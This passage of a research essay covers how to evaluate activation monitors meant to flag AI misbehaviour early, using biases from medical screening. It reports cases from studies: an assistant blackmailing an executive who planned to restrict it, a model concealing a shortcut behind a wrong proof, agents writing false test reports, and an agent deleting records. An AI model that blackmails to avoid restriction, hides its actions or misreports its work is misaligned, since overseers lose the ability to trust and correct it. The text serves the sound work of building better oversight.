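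Bulut used 256 attempts at each of 128 maths problems to reconstruct a published result, in which a probe predicted success from the first few tokens. The pooled AUROC was close to the original, but the AUROC within the 22 problems with enough failures and successes to compare was at chance. Probes fitted to individual problems found a signal in three of them, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. Failures were rare on these three problems, and in two of them the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had answered without reasoning. So activations can reveal that a particular attempt is going wrong, but the original probe had not picked this up.

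### Runs with the same beginning

If two runs contain exactly the same tokens up to some point, their activations up to that point are also the same, so no monitor can distinguish the one that will end badly. If a monitor appears to, information from later in the run has probably leaked into the test. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found such a leak when they rebuilt a published failure predictor. Its AUROC was 0.630 a quarter of the way through each run, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it a similar amount of the run. The quarter mark depends on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends and was itself a fairly good predictor of failure.

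Pairs with a shared beginning are especially useful for monitors based on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions and recorded its activations on the stories. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over that emotion's stories minus the average over all the emotions. A developer could monitor the "desperate" vector to try to catch a model that is about to do something drastic.

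In one test, an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that an executive named Kyle is about to restrict it and is having an affair. The "desperate" reading was high while Alex planned to blackmail Kyle, but it had already risen sharply on an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the text at hand. They are not tied to the assistant, and they worked in much the same way for users and for characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2". When a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, the "terrified" reading went up, although the user expressed no fear.

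Sofroniew and colleagues also ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each. Versions with a higher "desperate" reading just before the reply tended to produce more blackmail. That reading is identical in all 50 runs of a version, so a developer can use it to rank the versions by risk but not to predict which runs of a version will end in blackmail (its AUROC within a version is exactly 0.5). A developer who stopped every run with a high reading would also stop that version's harmless runs.

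Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, reached a similar conclusion with Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. They used emotion vectors in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But in two versions with the same beginning, the model's states were indistinguishable until the first input that differed. Any alarm before that point would have reflected the shared scene, whatever the model went on to do.

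### New domains and unrelated directions

A probe that detects an intention should also work on topics absent from its training data. In a second experiment, Fomin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unsafe beginnings of answers and tried to use the activations at the last token to predict what the model would do next. A probe could identify the domain of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained a probe on one domain and tested it on another, it showed no gain in five of the six combinations.

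Their third method failed more completely. They found a direction in the activations that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from the original (an AUROC of 1.000). The direction could identify which model was running, which a developer already knows, but it did not raise an alarm before the model acted. The score did not cross the threshold in any of 143 contexts taken from just before the assistant's turn, or in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe beginning supplied by the researchers.

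Other probes have transferred better than these three monitors. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes linear probes on a 7-billion-parameter model acting as an agent on multi-step tasks in a simulated environment. The probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, far better than predictors based on the agent's behaviour or on random projections of the activations, and they also worked on task types absent from the training data. The task could be identified from the activations with 83.4% accuracy, so task difficulty could still account for part of the 0.989. It seems unlikely to account for all of it, since a probe that had learned only which tasks were hard would have struggled with new types.

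Comparisons with unrelated directions also matter when researchers use steering to argue that a monitor has found a cause of the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, while adding the "calm" vector made it rarer. This is good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, but a strong push in almost any direction could change what a model does, so the effect has to be larger than that of a vector with no plausible connection to blackmail. When Fomin and colleagues compared the emotion vectors in Gemma with vectors for cats, weather, sports and geography, the effect of emotion looked less specific, though this result may not carry over to Claude.

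*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers another explanation for the steering results. The vectors may capture features of a situation that people tend to describe in emotional terms, such as running out of options. Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an episode in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading fell when the model settled on a trivial shortcut, and the "satisfied" reading rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which the same model concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed those episodes with a different method, which found active features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion readings stayed flat in those episodes, a monitor for desperation would miss this kind of concealment.

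## Measure how early the flag comes

A monitor that detects the model's state still has to do so early enough for someone to act. It is easy to choose a measure of an early flag's benefit that shows a large improvement even when the monitor has prevented nothing.

### A run that fails whatever happens

Suppose an AI agent tidying a company's storage deletes the customer records at step 50, and nothing the developer does after an alarm can prevent the deletion. A monitor that reads the agent's output fires at step 48, when the agent writes the deletion command. An activation monitor fires at step 20.

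The developer tries each monitor on many such runs and checks whether the records still exist ten steps after each alarm. With the output monitor, this check comes at step 58, when the records are gone in every run, while with the activation monitor it comes at step 30, when they are all intact. The share of runs free of harm ten steps after the alarm is therefore 0% with the output monitor and 100% with the activation monitor, even though the agent deletes the records at step 50 in both groups.

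This is lead-time bias. If the early monitor fires L steps sooner than the late one, and the response to its flag delays the harm by D steps, then

(time from early flag to harm) − (time from late flag to harm) = L + D.

L is how much earlier the flag comes, and only D is an effect on the harm. In the example, the time from flag to harm grows from 2 steps to 30, but all 28 extra steps are L.

The US National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*, a guide to screening statistics, gives a medical example. A man with a cough and weight loss learns at 67 that he has lung cancer and dies at 70. If a scan had found the cancer when he was 60 and he had still died at 70, the five-year survival of patients like him would have risen from 0% to 100%. In a survey of 412 doctors, 76% wrongly thought that better five-year survival proves a screening test saves lives, almost as many as the 81% who thought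 lower mortality proves it.

### Counting from the start of every run

The remedy is to measure time from a point that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as the start of the run, and to count harms over all runs, flagged or not. If the developer assigns 10,000 runs to each monitor and the agent deletes the records in 100 runs of each group, the activation monitor has prevented no deletions, however early its flags were. If the agent deletes the records in 70 runs with the activation monitor and 100 with the other, the activation monitor may have prevented about 30 deletions.

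The count has to include unflagged runs because each monitor determines which runs are flagged. A monitor that flags many more harmless runs will lower the share of flagged runs that end in harm without preventing any harm. The count should also continue until the task is finished. If the response to a flag only delays the agent, and it deletes the records at step 70, a count that stopped at step 60 would record a success.

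Medical trials work the same way. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* (Farina and Cirillo, 2024) explains that researchers may measure time from when they assign people to groups, and often compare death rates in screened and unscreened populations. In a 15-year trial in Kerala, India, the districts offered screening had 15.4 deaths from oral cancer per 100,000 person-years and the others had 17.1, a difference that chance could explain. Among people who used tobacco or alcohol, screening lowered the death rate by 24%.

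Researchers who only have survival times from diagnosis can estimate the lead time and subtract it, but the result depends on the method. *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* reviews earlier attempts. Studies that adjusted for features such as tumour size found that screening helped, while two that also subtracted an estimated lead time came to different conclusions. A developer who controls the runs can avoid this problem by counting time from the start of each run.

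### What a lead-time measurement needs

Lead time is worth measuring even though it can mislead, because an alarm gives people extra time to act only if it comes before they would have noticed the failure anyway. Measuring it properly requires a known onset, a threshold chosen in advance and a comparison with chance.

When researchers haven't located the onset of a failure, they have to measure an alarm's lead from some other event. De Negri and colleagues point out that PrefixGuard, a monitor for AI agents, measures its lead from the end of the run. If an agent goes wrong at step 30 and stops at step 90, an alarm at step 60 counts as 30 steps early, although it came 30 steps late. Even evaluations that locate the onset can score the same alarm differently. De Negri and colleagues describe one test of harmful-text monitors that accepts any alarm up to the end of the first unsafe sentence,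 and another that accepts only alarms inside that sentence.

Almost any monitor fires early if its threshold is low enough. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the test results can pick whichever value makes the lead time look best. They should set it using separate data, at an error rate the developer could accept in use.

Chance matters because a monitor that fires at random will sometimes fire before a failure. Researchers who predict epileptic seizures have a formula for this, given in *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction*. If a random monitor raises r false alarms per hour, and an alarm counts as correct when the seizure falls within a window of w hours, the chance of predicting any one seizure by luck is

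P ≈ 1 − e^(−r × w).

With one false alarm every five hours and a half-hour window, the chance P that random alarms would predict a given seizure is about 9.5%. Over ten seizures, they would predict three or more about 6% of the time and four or more about 1% of the time. Predicting three out of ten would therefore be only weak evidence that a monitor had detected a real signal.

### PREWARN

De Negri and colleagues built these requirements into a protocol called PREWARN. Researchers first mark the onset in every failing response. They set the monitor's threshold on validation data so that its error rate stays within a chosen limit. They then run the monitor on new responses and compare each alarm with the onset.

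They applied it to the repetitive loops described earlier. Three open models, Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each gave ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts, mostly in mathematics, programming, medicine and instruction following. Between 3% and 9% of the answers in the main test ended in a loop. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers corrected these marks in the test data.

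The main probes were linear and read one layer of the unchanged model. The researchers trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop began, so that they would learn its early signs. They set each threshold so that no more than 5% of healthy validation responses triggered an alarm. For comparison, they used random alarms with the same 5% limit and a rule that flagged a response only when it reached the maximum of 4,096 tokens.

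| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| AUROC, length rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| First alarm before the onset, probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| First alarm before the onset, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm, probe | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before onset | 108 tokens after onset |

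AUROC is nearly useless for measuring how early a flag comes. The length rule scores almost perfectly because every looping response runs to the limit, which is also why it can never give a warning. Random scores reach an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 because long responses give them more chances to produce a high value. De Negri and colleagues also tested real probes, keeping only the highest token score in each response. The AUROC stayed the same, but the share of alarms that came before the onset fell to 1% or 2%.

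The percentages in the table cover only the looping responses that triggered an alarm. The probes triggered one on at least 99% of all looping responses, but the random alarms went off on only about a third. Random alarms gave an early warning for about 8% of all looping responses on Apertus, 10% on Llama and 6% on Mistral, so the probes did considerably better than chance on all three models.

On Apertus and Llama, the probes seem to detect an approaching loop. The Apertus probe flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the onset, compared with 6% of earlier tokens. Rules that measured repetition in the text warned little more often than random alarms did, because repeated text appears only after the first pass through the loop. Response length may still explain some of the probes' success. Loops on these two models usually start after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe that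 had learned to recognise long responses would also fire before many loops.

The Mistral probe flagged tokens just before the onset no more often than earlier ones. It found almost every loop, but usually after the loop had begun. The researchers tried to improve all the probes by training them together with small additions to the model's layers, which requires a second pass through those layers. On Apertus, this raised the share of tokens just before the onset that were flagged from 19% to 52%, but the share of responses with an early first alarm rose only from 66% to 70%. Most of the new flags fell in responses that already had an early one.

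### How much the lead depends on the test

A probe's lead time depends on its alarm threshold. When De Negri and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of healthy responses, the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models. When they allowed 10%, it came 253 tokens before the onset on Apertus and 368 tokens before it on Llama. Two probes' lead times can therefore be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate.

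The warnings were also weaker on programming contests and medical reasoning, two kinds of prompt that were not in the probes' training data. The share of first alarms that came before the onset fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, where random alarms reached 20%. The threshold probably explains part of this drop. Only about 0.3% of healthy responses to these prompts raised an alarm, so the same threshold was much stricter in practice. A developer could recalibrate the threshold on the new prompts and lower it, which might recover some of the lost warning.

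Whether an alarm counts as early or late can depend on where the onset is placed. De Negri and colleagues put it at the first token of the loop's first pass, before a reader could know that the text would repeat. The Mistral probe's median alarm came 108 tokens after that point. If each pass took 150 tokens and they had put the onset at the start of the second pass, the median alarm would have come 42 tokens before it.

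Labelling errors have a similar effect. On the unfamiliar prompts, the Apertus probe's median first alarm came 68 tokens before the onset under the language model's labels, but 33 tokens after the onset when people had corrected those labels. Only about 25 responses looped in that test, so a few misplaced onsets could move the median a long way. An intention to deceive has no obvious first token, so researchers studying deception should report how the lead changes under several reasonable placements of the onset.

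### Sepsis alarms that followed the doctors

Lead-time bias makes evaluators think an alarm prevented harm when it only came early. They can also mistakenly call an alarm early when people had already noticed the problem.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good example because fast treatment saves lives and doctors often start it before a patient meets the formal criteria. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program used in hundreds of US hospitals, calculated a risk score every 20 minutes from the patient's electronic record. The record contains doctors' orders as well as measurements such as blood pressure, and the model used antibiotics as one of its predictors.

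In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. They took the first such order as a sign that someone suspected sepsis, and tested the model's scores over three periods.

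| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Until the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% |

Before doctors reacted, the Epic model was no better than guessing. Part of the fall in its AUROC occurred because patients' records contain less information early in their stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the second and third periods, but only from 0.60 to 0.51, so the Epic model probably depended on the doctors' suspicions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a similar problem in two county emergency departments, where the same version of the Epic model gave doctors a median lead time of 0 minutes.

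A later version of the model has done much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first sign that a doctor suspected it. Its correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the health system.

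Some of this success may be circular, because the alerts were live during the study and the definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help create the case it appeared to predict. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The effect was probably small, since sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived.

The official onset can also come too late to be a useful reference. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. An alarm five hours before onset would look early but come two hours after the average time these clinicians recommended starting treatment.

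### Suspicion in an agent's context

A monitor of AI agents could get the same undeserved credit. Suppose a user notices that a coding agent has skipped a test and types, "Did you really run this?" The agent then writes a false report. The user's question changes the agent's activations, and a probe may give a high score partly because someone is now asking about honesty. The flag comes before the false report, but the user learns nothing new from it.

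In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) stress that a doctor's order can make a model look more useful than it is, even if the order is available at the time of the prediction. This differs from ordinary data leakage, in which a test gives a model information from the future. They recommend choosing an observable sign of recognition in advance, testing the model on the period before it, and repeating the analysis with other plausible signs. For an AI agent, the sign could be a sceptical question from the user, an alarm from another monitor, or an error message that would have led somebody to investigate.

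Yang and colleagues want the stronger claim, that a model recognises a change before doctors do, to be backed by an independent judgement of when the change became recognisable. Reviewers would assess the record at fixed times, using only what was available at each point and without seeing the model's scores. Their assessments would narrow that time to an interval. If reviewers of an agent's run find no sign of trouble at step 30 but clear signs at step 40, an alarm at step 35 could have come before or after the problem became recognisable. Researchers should report such alarms separately.

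### Usable lead time

An alarm can be early by all these standards and still leave too little time to act, so seizure researchers reserve an interval after the alarm for the patient to take precautions. *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network* counts an alarm as false if the seizure begins during that interval. The length of the interval can change the results considerably. In *Ngram-Derived Pattern Recognition for the Detection and Prediction of Epileptic Seizures*, the best version of the method predicted 68% of seizures with a 10-minute interval, 66% with 20 minutes and 47% with 30.

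For an AI monitor, the equivalent is

usable lead time = (last moment when the response still works) − (time of the flag) − (time needed to respond).

Now suppose that stopping the agent before step 50 does save the customer records. If an engineer needs the equivalent of 25 steps to read the alarm and react, the activation monitor's flag at step 20 lets the engineer stop the agent at step 45, but the output monitor's flag at step 48 comes too late. If a program can stop the agent within one step, either flag comes early enough to save the records, and the activation monitor's 28-step lead has no benefit. Similarly, according to the National Cancer Institute, screening can save lives only if earlier treatment works better than later treatment.

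The leads that De Negri and colleagues measured are too short for human review. At 50 tokens per second, 172 tokens take about three and a half seconds. A program could stop the response, steer the model or generate a new continuation in that time, but the researchers have not tested whether any of these prevents the loop. Some alarms also come much later than the median, so a developer who needs 100 tokens to respond needs to know what share of all failures the monitor flags at least that far ahead.

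An alarm after the onset can still be useful if the harm builds gradually. The Mistral probe typically fired 108 tokens into a loop, while the length rule fired about 3,700 tokens in. Stopping the response at the probe's alarm would avoid most of the wasted computation, even though PREWARN correctly counts the alarm as late.

The last moment at which a flag is useful also depends on how the developer responds to it. Merrill and Srivastava found that the chance of a deceptive ending can jump at a single sentence of a model's reasoning. If a monitor fires just after such a jump, regenerating from that point will probably produce another deception, so the developer would have to regenerate from an earlier sentence. But the developer could still block the final message at any time before the model sends it.

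## Choose the runs so that slow cases do not dominate

Researchers can measure lead time only for the states a monitor catches, and a monitor is more likely to catch long-lasting states. If those states are also less dangerous, the flagged runs will turn out better than the rest even when nobody responds usefully to the flags. This is the counterpart of length bias in cancer screening.

Berry (2008), in *The screening mammography paradox*, considers it more important than lead-time bias, at least in breast cancer. He was commenting on a study in which women with screen-detected tumours lived longer than women whose tumours caused symptoms, even after the researchers adjusted for disease stage and other known predictors. Fast-growing tumours often cause symptoms between one scan and the next, so a tumour found by a scan is more likely to be slow-growing, even if it looks identical to one found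 through symptoms. Berry had published a similar result himself, and after a long conversation with him a reporter still wrote it up under the headline "Mammograms Boost Survival Odds".

### How duration affects the chance of a catch

The detectable window is the stretch of a run in which a monitor could read the target state. It ends when the harm begins or the state passes, and medicine calls it the sojourn time. Suppose a monitor checks every D steps and always recognises the state if it is present at a check. If the window lasts L steps and starts at a random point between checks, then

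chance of a catch = min(1, L/D).

With a check every 40 steps, a 2-step window has a 5% chance of containing one, because only 2 of its 40 possible starting points include a check. A window of 40 steps or more always contains one. Berry compares screening to taking a crisp from a new bag, where you are likely to pick a big one.

Some failures, perhaps including the Mistral loops that De Negri and colleagues studied, may have no detectable stage before the harm, and more frequent checks would not help with those.

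In an invented example, a model enters the target state 1,000 times. Half of these episodes are slow and usually harmless, and the other half are fast and usually harmful.

| | Slow states | Fast states | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Detectable window | 40 steps | 2 steps | |
| End in harm | 50 (10%) | 400 (80%) | 450 (45%) |
| Caught by a check every 40 steps | 500 | 25 | 525 |
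| Caught and end in harm | 50 | 20 | 70 (13% of those caught) |

Suppose the developer now responds to every flag by adding a reminder to the agent's instructions, and the reminder has no effect. There are still 450 harms, but 380 of them come from fast states that the monitor missed, so only 13% of the flagged states end in harm. If the developer compares this with the 45% figure from earlier tests, the reminder will seem to have prevented more than two-thirds of the harm.

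Counting harms over all runs would expose the mistake, as it does with lead-time bias. Massat, Sasieni and colleagues (2013), in *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme*, point out that length bias affects survival comparisons among diagnosed people, but not the number of cases or deaths in the whole population.

Length bias also affects estimates of overdiagnosis, which Berry describes as a special case of length bias. In the example, 455 of the 525 caught states (87%) are harmless, compared with 55% of all states. The 87% is correct for this monitor's flags but not for the state in general. The same probe run on a different schedule would have a different overdiagnosis rate.

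Unlike slow tumours, slow states in AI models may not be milder than fast ones. A model that plans a deception over hundreds of steps might be more likely to go through with it than one that considers it for a sentence. In that case the flagged states would be more harmful than average, and a response that worked could look useless.

### Reading every step

An activation monitor can read every token, so it might seem to avoid the problem. But it can still miss a state that is present. If it has an independent chance q of recognising the state at each step, then

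chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − q)^L.

With q = 0.05, the monitor catches 87% of the slow states (436) and 10% of the fast ones (49). About 83 of these 485 states (17%) end in harm, which is little better than the 13% from checking every 40 steps. The share rises to 40% with q = 0.5 and nearly 45% with q = 0.9, so the bias becomes small only when the monitor detects the state almost immediately. But raising q by lowering the threshold will also produce more false positives.

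The independence assumption probably exaggerates the bias. Neighbouring tokens often have similar activations, so a probe that misses a state at one token will tend to miss it at the next. If every reading of a state gave the same result, the probe would catch the state with probability q regardless of its length, and there would be no length bias. Real monitors presumably fall between full independence and identical readings.

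Some common ways of reducing false positives make the bias worse. If a monitor averages its scores over 40 steps, a 2-step state accounts for only two of those scores. If it requires three high scores in a row, it can't catch a 2-step state.

### Studying only the runs that failed

Researchers can also distort the sample by selecting runs that failed and then looking for a signal that came before the failure. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this can produce convincing warning signals even when there was nothing to warn of.

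Ecologists look for signs that a population or a lake is approaching a tipping point. In theory, its fluctuations should grow larger and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely. Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 simulated populations still collapsed by chance. Many of these showed significantly stronger warning trends than populations that survived under the same conditions.

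This happens because a population near its normal size tends to return to that size, so it can reach the threshold only through a rapid series of unlucky steps. Such a series looks like larger, more closely related fluctuations. Boettiger and Hastings do not count these signals as successful predictions, even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the warning each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse.

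The fallacy takes its name from courtrooms. In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that had rested on the argument that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the culprit. That is different from the chance that a person who matches is innocent, since a city of millions might contain several matches. People make the corresponding mistake with monitors when they confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs fail and a signal precedes 90 of the failures, which is a sensitivity of 90%. If the signal also appears in 60% of the successful runs, it appears in 6,030 runs altogether, and only 1.5% of those fail, which is its positive predictive value.

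A comparison with survivors can change the conclusion. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) used temperature records from ten honeybee hives in Italy. Five had a severe mite infestation and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. In the collapsing hives, the temperature often became more variable, as the theory predicts. But similar trends appeared in the healthy hives, and the AUROC for rising variance was 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes. The best indicator was a falling average temperature, with an AUROC of 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise figures, but someone who had studied only the five collapses could easily have concluded that rising variance works as a warning.

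### A robot monitor tested within failed runs

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In a simulator, Mahato and Ren covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe on the model's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

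Within the failed runs, the probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method that measured how much the robot's actions changed when the image moved slightly performed at chance. But when Mahato and Ren set an alarm threshold and ran the monitor on clean images, it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run.

Some of those warnings may have been justified, because the robot also fails on clean images. The number of warnings depends on the threshold, which was set so that 5% of the scores on clean images exceeded it. Each warning lasted three steps and warnings covered 2.63% of all steps, which implies runs of roughly 380 steps. Over that many steps, even a small error rate produces several alarms, which an AUROC calculated within failed runs does not reflect.

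The 0.972 is probably also too high because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have been matching test episodes to similar ones from training. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC within failed runs fell to 0.689, even with the same tasks and starting positions. Adding the successful runs to that test raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.725. Leaving out successful runs therefore hides false alarms, though it does not always raise the AUROC.

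The failure labels also depended on how the run ended. A program marked a failure when the robot dropped an object, grasped the wrong one or stopped making progress, but deleted the mark if the run later succeeded. A flag just before a drop therefore counted as correct only if the run went on to fail. This rule is reasonable if the named harm is failing the whole task, but not if the drop itself does damage.

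### Checking outcomes only after a flag

Developers investigate flagged runs more closely than unflagged ones. If they investigate only flagged runs, they will never find a failure the monitor missed, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood marker called PSA is above a set level, so they know much less about how many men below that level have cancer.

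Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 invented patients.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found disease | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cases in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%, but was normal in only 35 of the 60 people without the disease (58%). The last row of the table corrects for the missing biopsies by assuming that two-thirds of all patients with abnormal scans have the disease, as do one in eight of those with normal scans. With this correction, the scan detects only 67 of 117 cases (57%) and is normal in 350 of 383 people without the disease (91%). Counting only the biopsied patients therefore makes the scan look more sensitive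 and more prone to false alarms than it is.

The correction works only if nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. A developer who checks only the unflagged runs that look suspicious, and then applies their failure rate to all unflagged runs, will overestimate how many failures the monitor missed. Checking a random sample of the unflagged runs avoids this.

Even then, the sample may have to be large. In the example, finding one missed case instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the definitive test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but most of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. They calculate that such a study is about as precise as one in which 100 people all have the definitive test.

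The monitor described earlier for the unattended coding agent flagged 600 of 1,000 false reports, leaving 400 among the 94,450 unflagged runs. If the developer checked 1,000 unflagged runs at random, they would expect to find about four false reports, but could easily find only one or as many as eight. The monitor's true sensitivity is 60%, but the developer would estimate it at 86% after finding one and 44% after finding eight. Checking 10,000 runs would usually give an estimate between 54% and 68%.

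For this harm, a program could compare every report with the test logs, so there would be no need to sample. Automatic checks can miss other problems, though. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 265 retail customer-service runs that a benchmark had scored as successes. In 21 of them, the agent had broken at least one of five rules for using its tools. A developer who relied on the benchmark's scores would count a flag on any of these runs as a false alarm.

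### Test sets with clear cases and long preparation

Failures are rare, so researchers often collect bad examples from one place and good examples from another. In medicine this tends to select very sick patients and very healthy controls. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a review of 184 studies in which this design made the odds ratio, a measure of a test's accuracy, about three times as high as in studies that recruited everyone from a single population. A threefold odds ratio does not mean three times as many correct results. Leaving out ambiguous cases also makes tests look more accurate. In studies of heart scans, counting unreadable scans as errors gave an AUROC of 0.93, while more lenient methods gave 0.96 to 0.99.

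Researchers who build the failures themselves can also make the detectable windows unusually long. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict an unethical act from the steps leading up to it. GPT-5-mini wrote its 1,000 action sequences, which come in ethical and unethical pairs and have five to ten steps each. In the unethical ones, every early step looks acceptable by itself but prepares the final act. For example, someone running PhD admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses how well applicants fit with the faculty, all to favour chosen candidates. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one.

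The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.774. The best language model, excluding the one that wrote the data, scored 0.839, and human reviewers scored 0.907. These scores are less impressive than they look, because half the sequences are unethical and a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.667. The human figure also excludes reviewers who scored below 0.3.

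The probe's score shows that some evidence of bad intentions is available in advance when the preparation is long. This result may not apply to an agent that behaves normally until it suddenly deletes a file, because the test contains no such cases. Scores generally improved as monitors received more of the preparatory steps. The probe read Llama's activations as Llama processed a story written by another model, so it did not detect an intention in the model that was acting.

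*PreAct-Bench* cannot be used to estimate overdiagnosis either, because the unethical act follows in every sequence with a hidden unethical aim. A real agent might begin the same preparation and then abandon it. A monitor that flagged every such case could still get a perfect score on this test.

### Drawing a fairer sample

The simplest remedy is to take consecutive runs. The developer chooses a period and a type of task in advance, then includes every qualifying run, even those that crashed or were hard to judge. Pavlou and colleagues report that studies without consecutive patients overestimated accuracy by about 50%, again measured as an odds ratio. In one study of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, doctors examined consecutive patients and detected 70% of the clots, while studies that selected patients differently reported 100%.

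If 1% of runs fail, though, a developer needs 10,000 consecutive runs to get 100 failures, and labelling them all may be too expensive. A cheaper method is to take all the failures and a random sample of the successes from the same runs. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that predictive values can't be calculated when the size of the original population is unknown. If the developer knows that the sample includes one in 50 successes, each sampled success can count as 50 in the calculation.

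The same method can correct for length bias if researchers know how long each window lasted. In the first example, the monitor caught only one in 20 fast states. Counting each of these as 20 gives 500 fast states with 400 harms, and adding the slow states brings the overall harm rate back to 45%. But the estimate depends heavily on the 25 fast states the monitor caught, and the method cannot recover states that the monitor had no chance of catching. The method also requires researchers to measure the whole window, for instance by storing the activations and reading every step afterwards.

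When window lengths are uncertain, researchers can still test how much they might affect the results. Massat and colleagues plan to assume two hidden groups of tumours, one easier to detect by screening and less likely to be fatal, and see how this changes their results. A developer could similarly calculate how many slow, mild states it would take to explain an apparent benefit of intervening.

Reporting results separately by window length reveals the problem without any correction. In the example, 10% of slow states and 80% of fast states end in harm whether or not the monitor catches them, so the useless reminder no longer seems to work. Huang and colleagues did something similar, training monitors to predict failures different numbers of steps ahead. Monitors with a longer range gave earlier warnings, but on one set of tasks they also caught fewer failures, which an average over all the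 ranges would have hidden.

Researchers should also separate results by the severity of the harm. If a monitor catches 90% of 950 minor errors and 10% of 50 serious ones, its overall sensitivity is 86%, even though it misses 45 of the serious errors.

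## Let flagged runs continue and count how many do harm

The most direct way to learn how many flagged states are harmless is to let the flagged runs continue and see how they end. If somebody stops every flagged run, we can't learn this even from a fair sample of runs. Doctors can seldom leave a suspected cancer alone, so they usually infer overdiagnosis from data on whole populations. Their estimates for breast cancer screening range from under 5% to about 50%.

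### Why the breast cancer estimates differ so much

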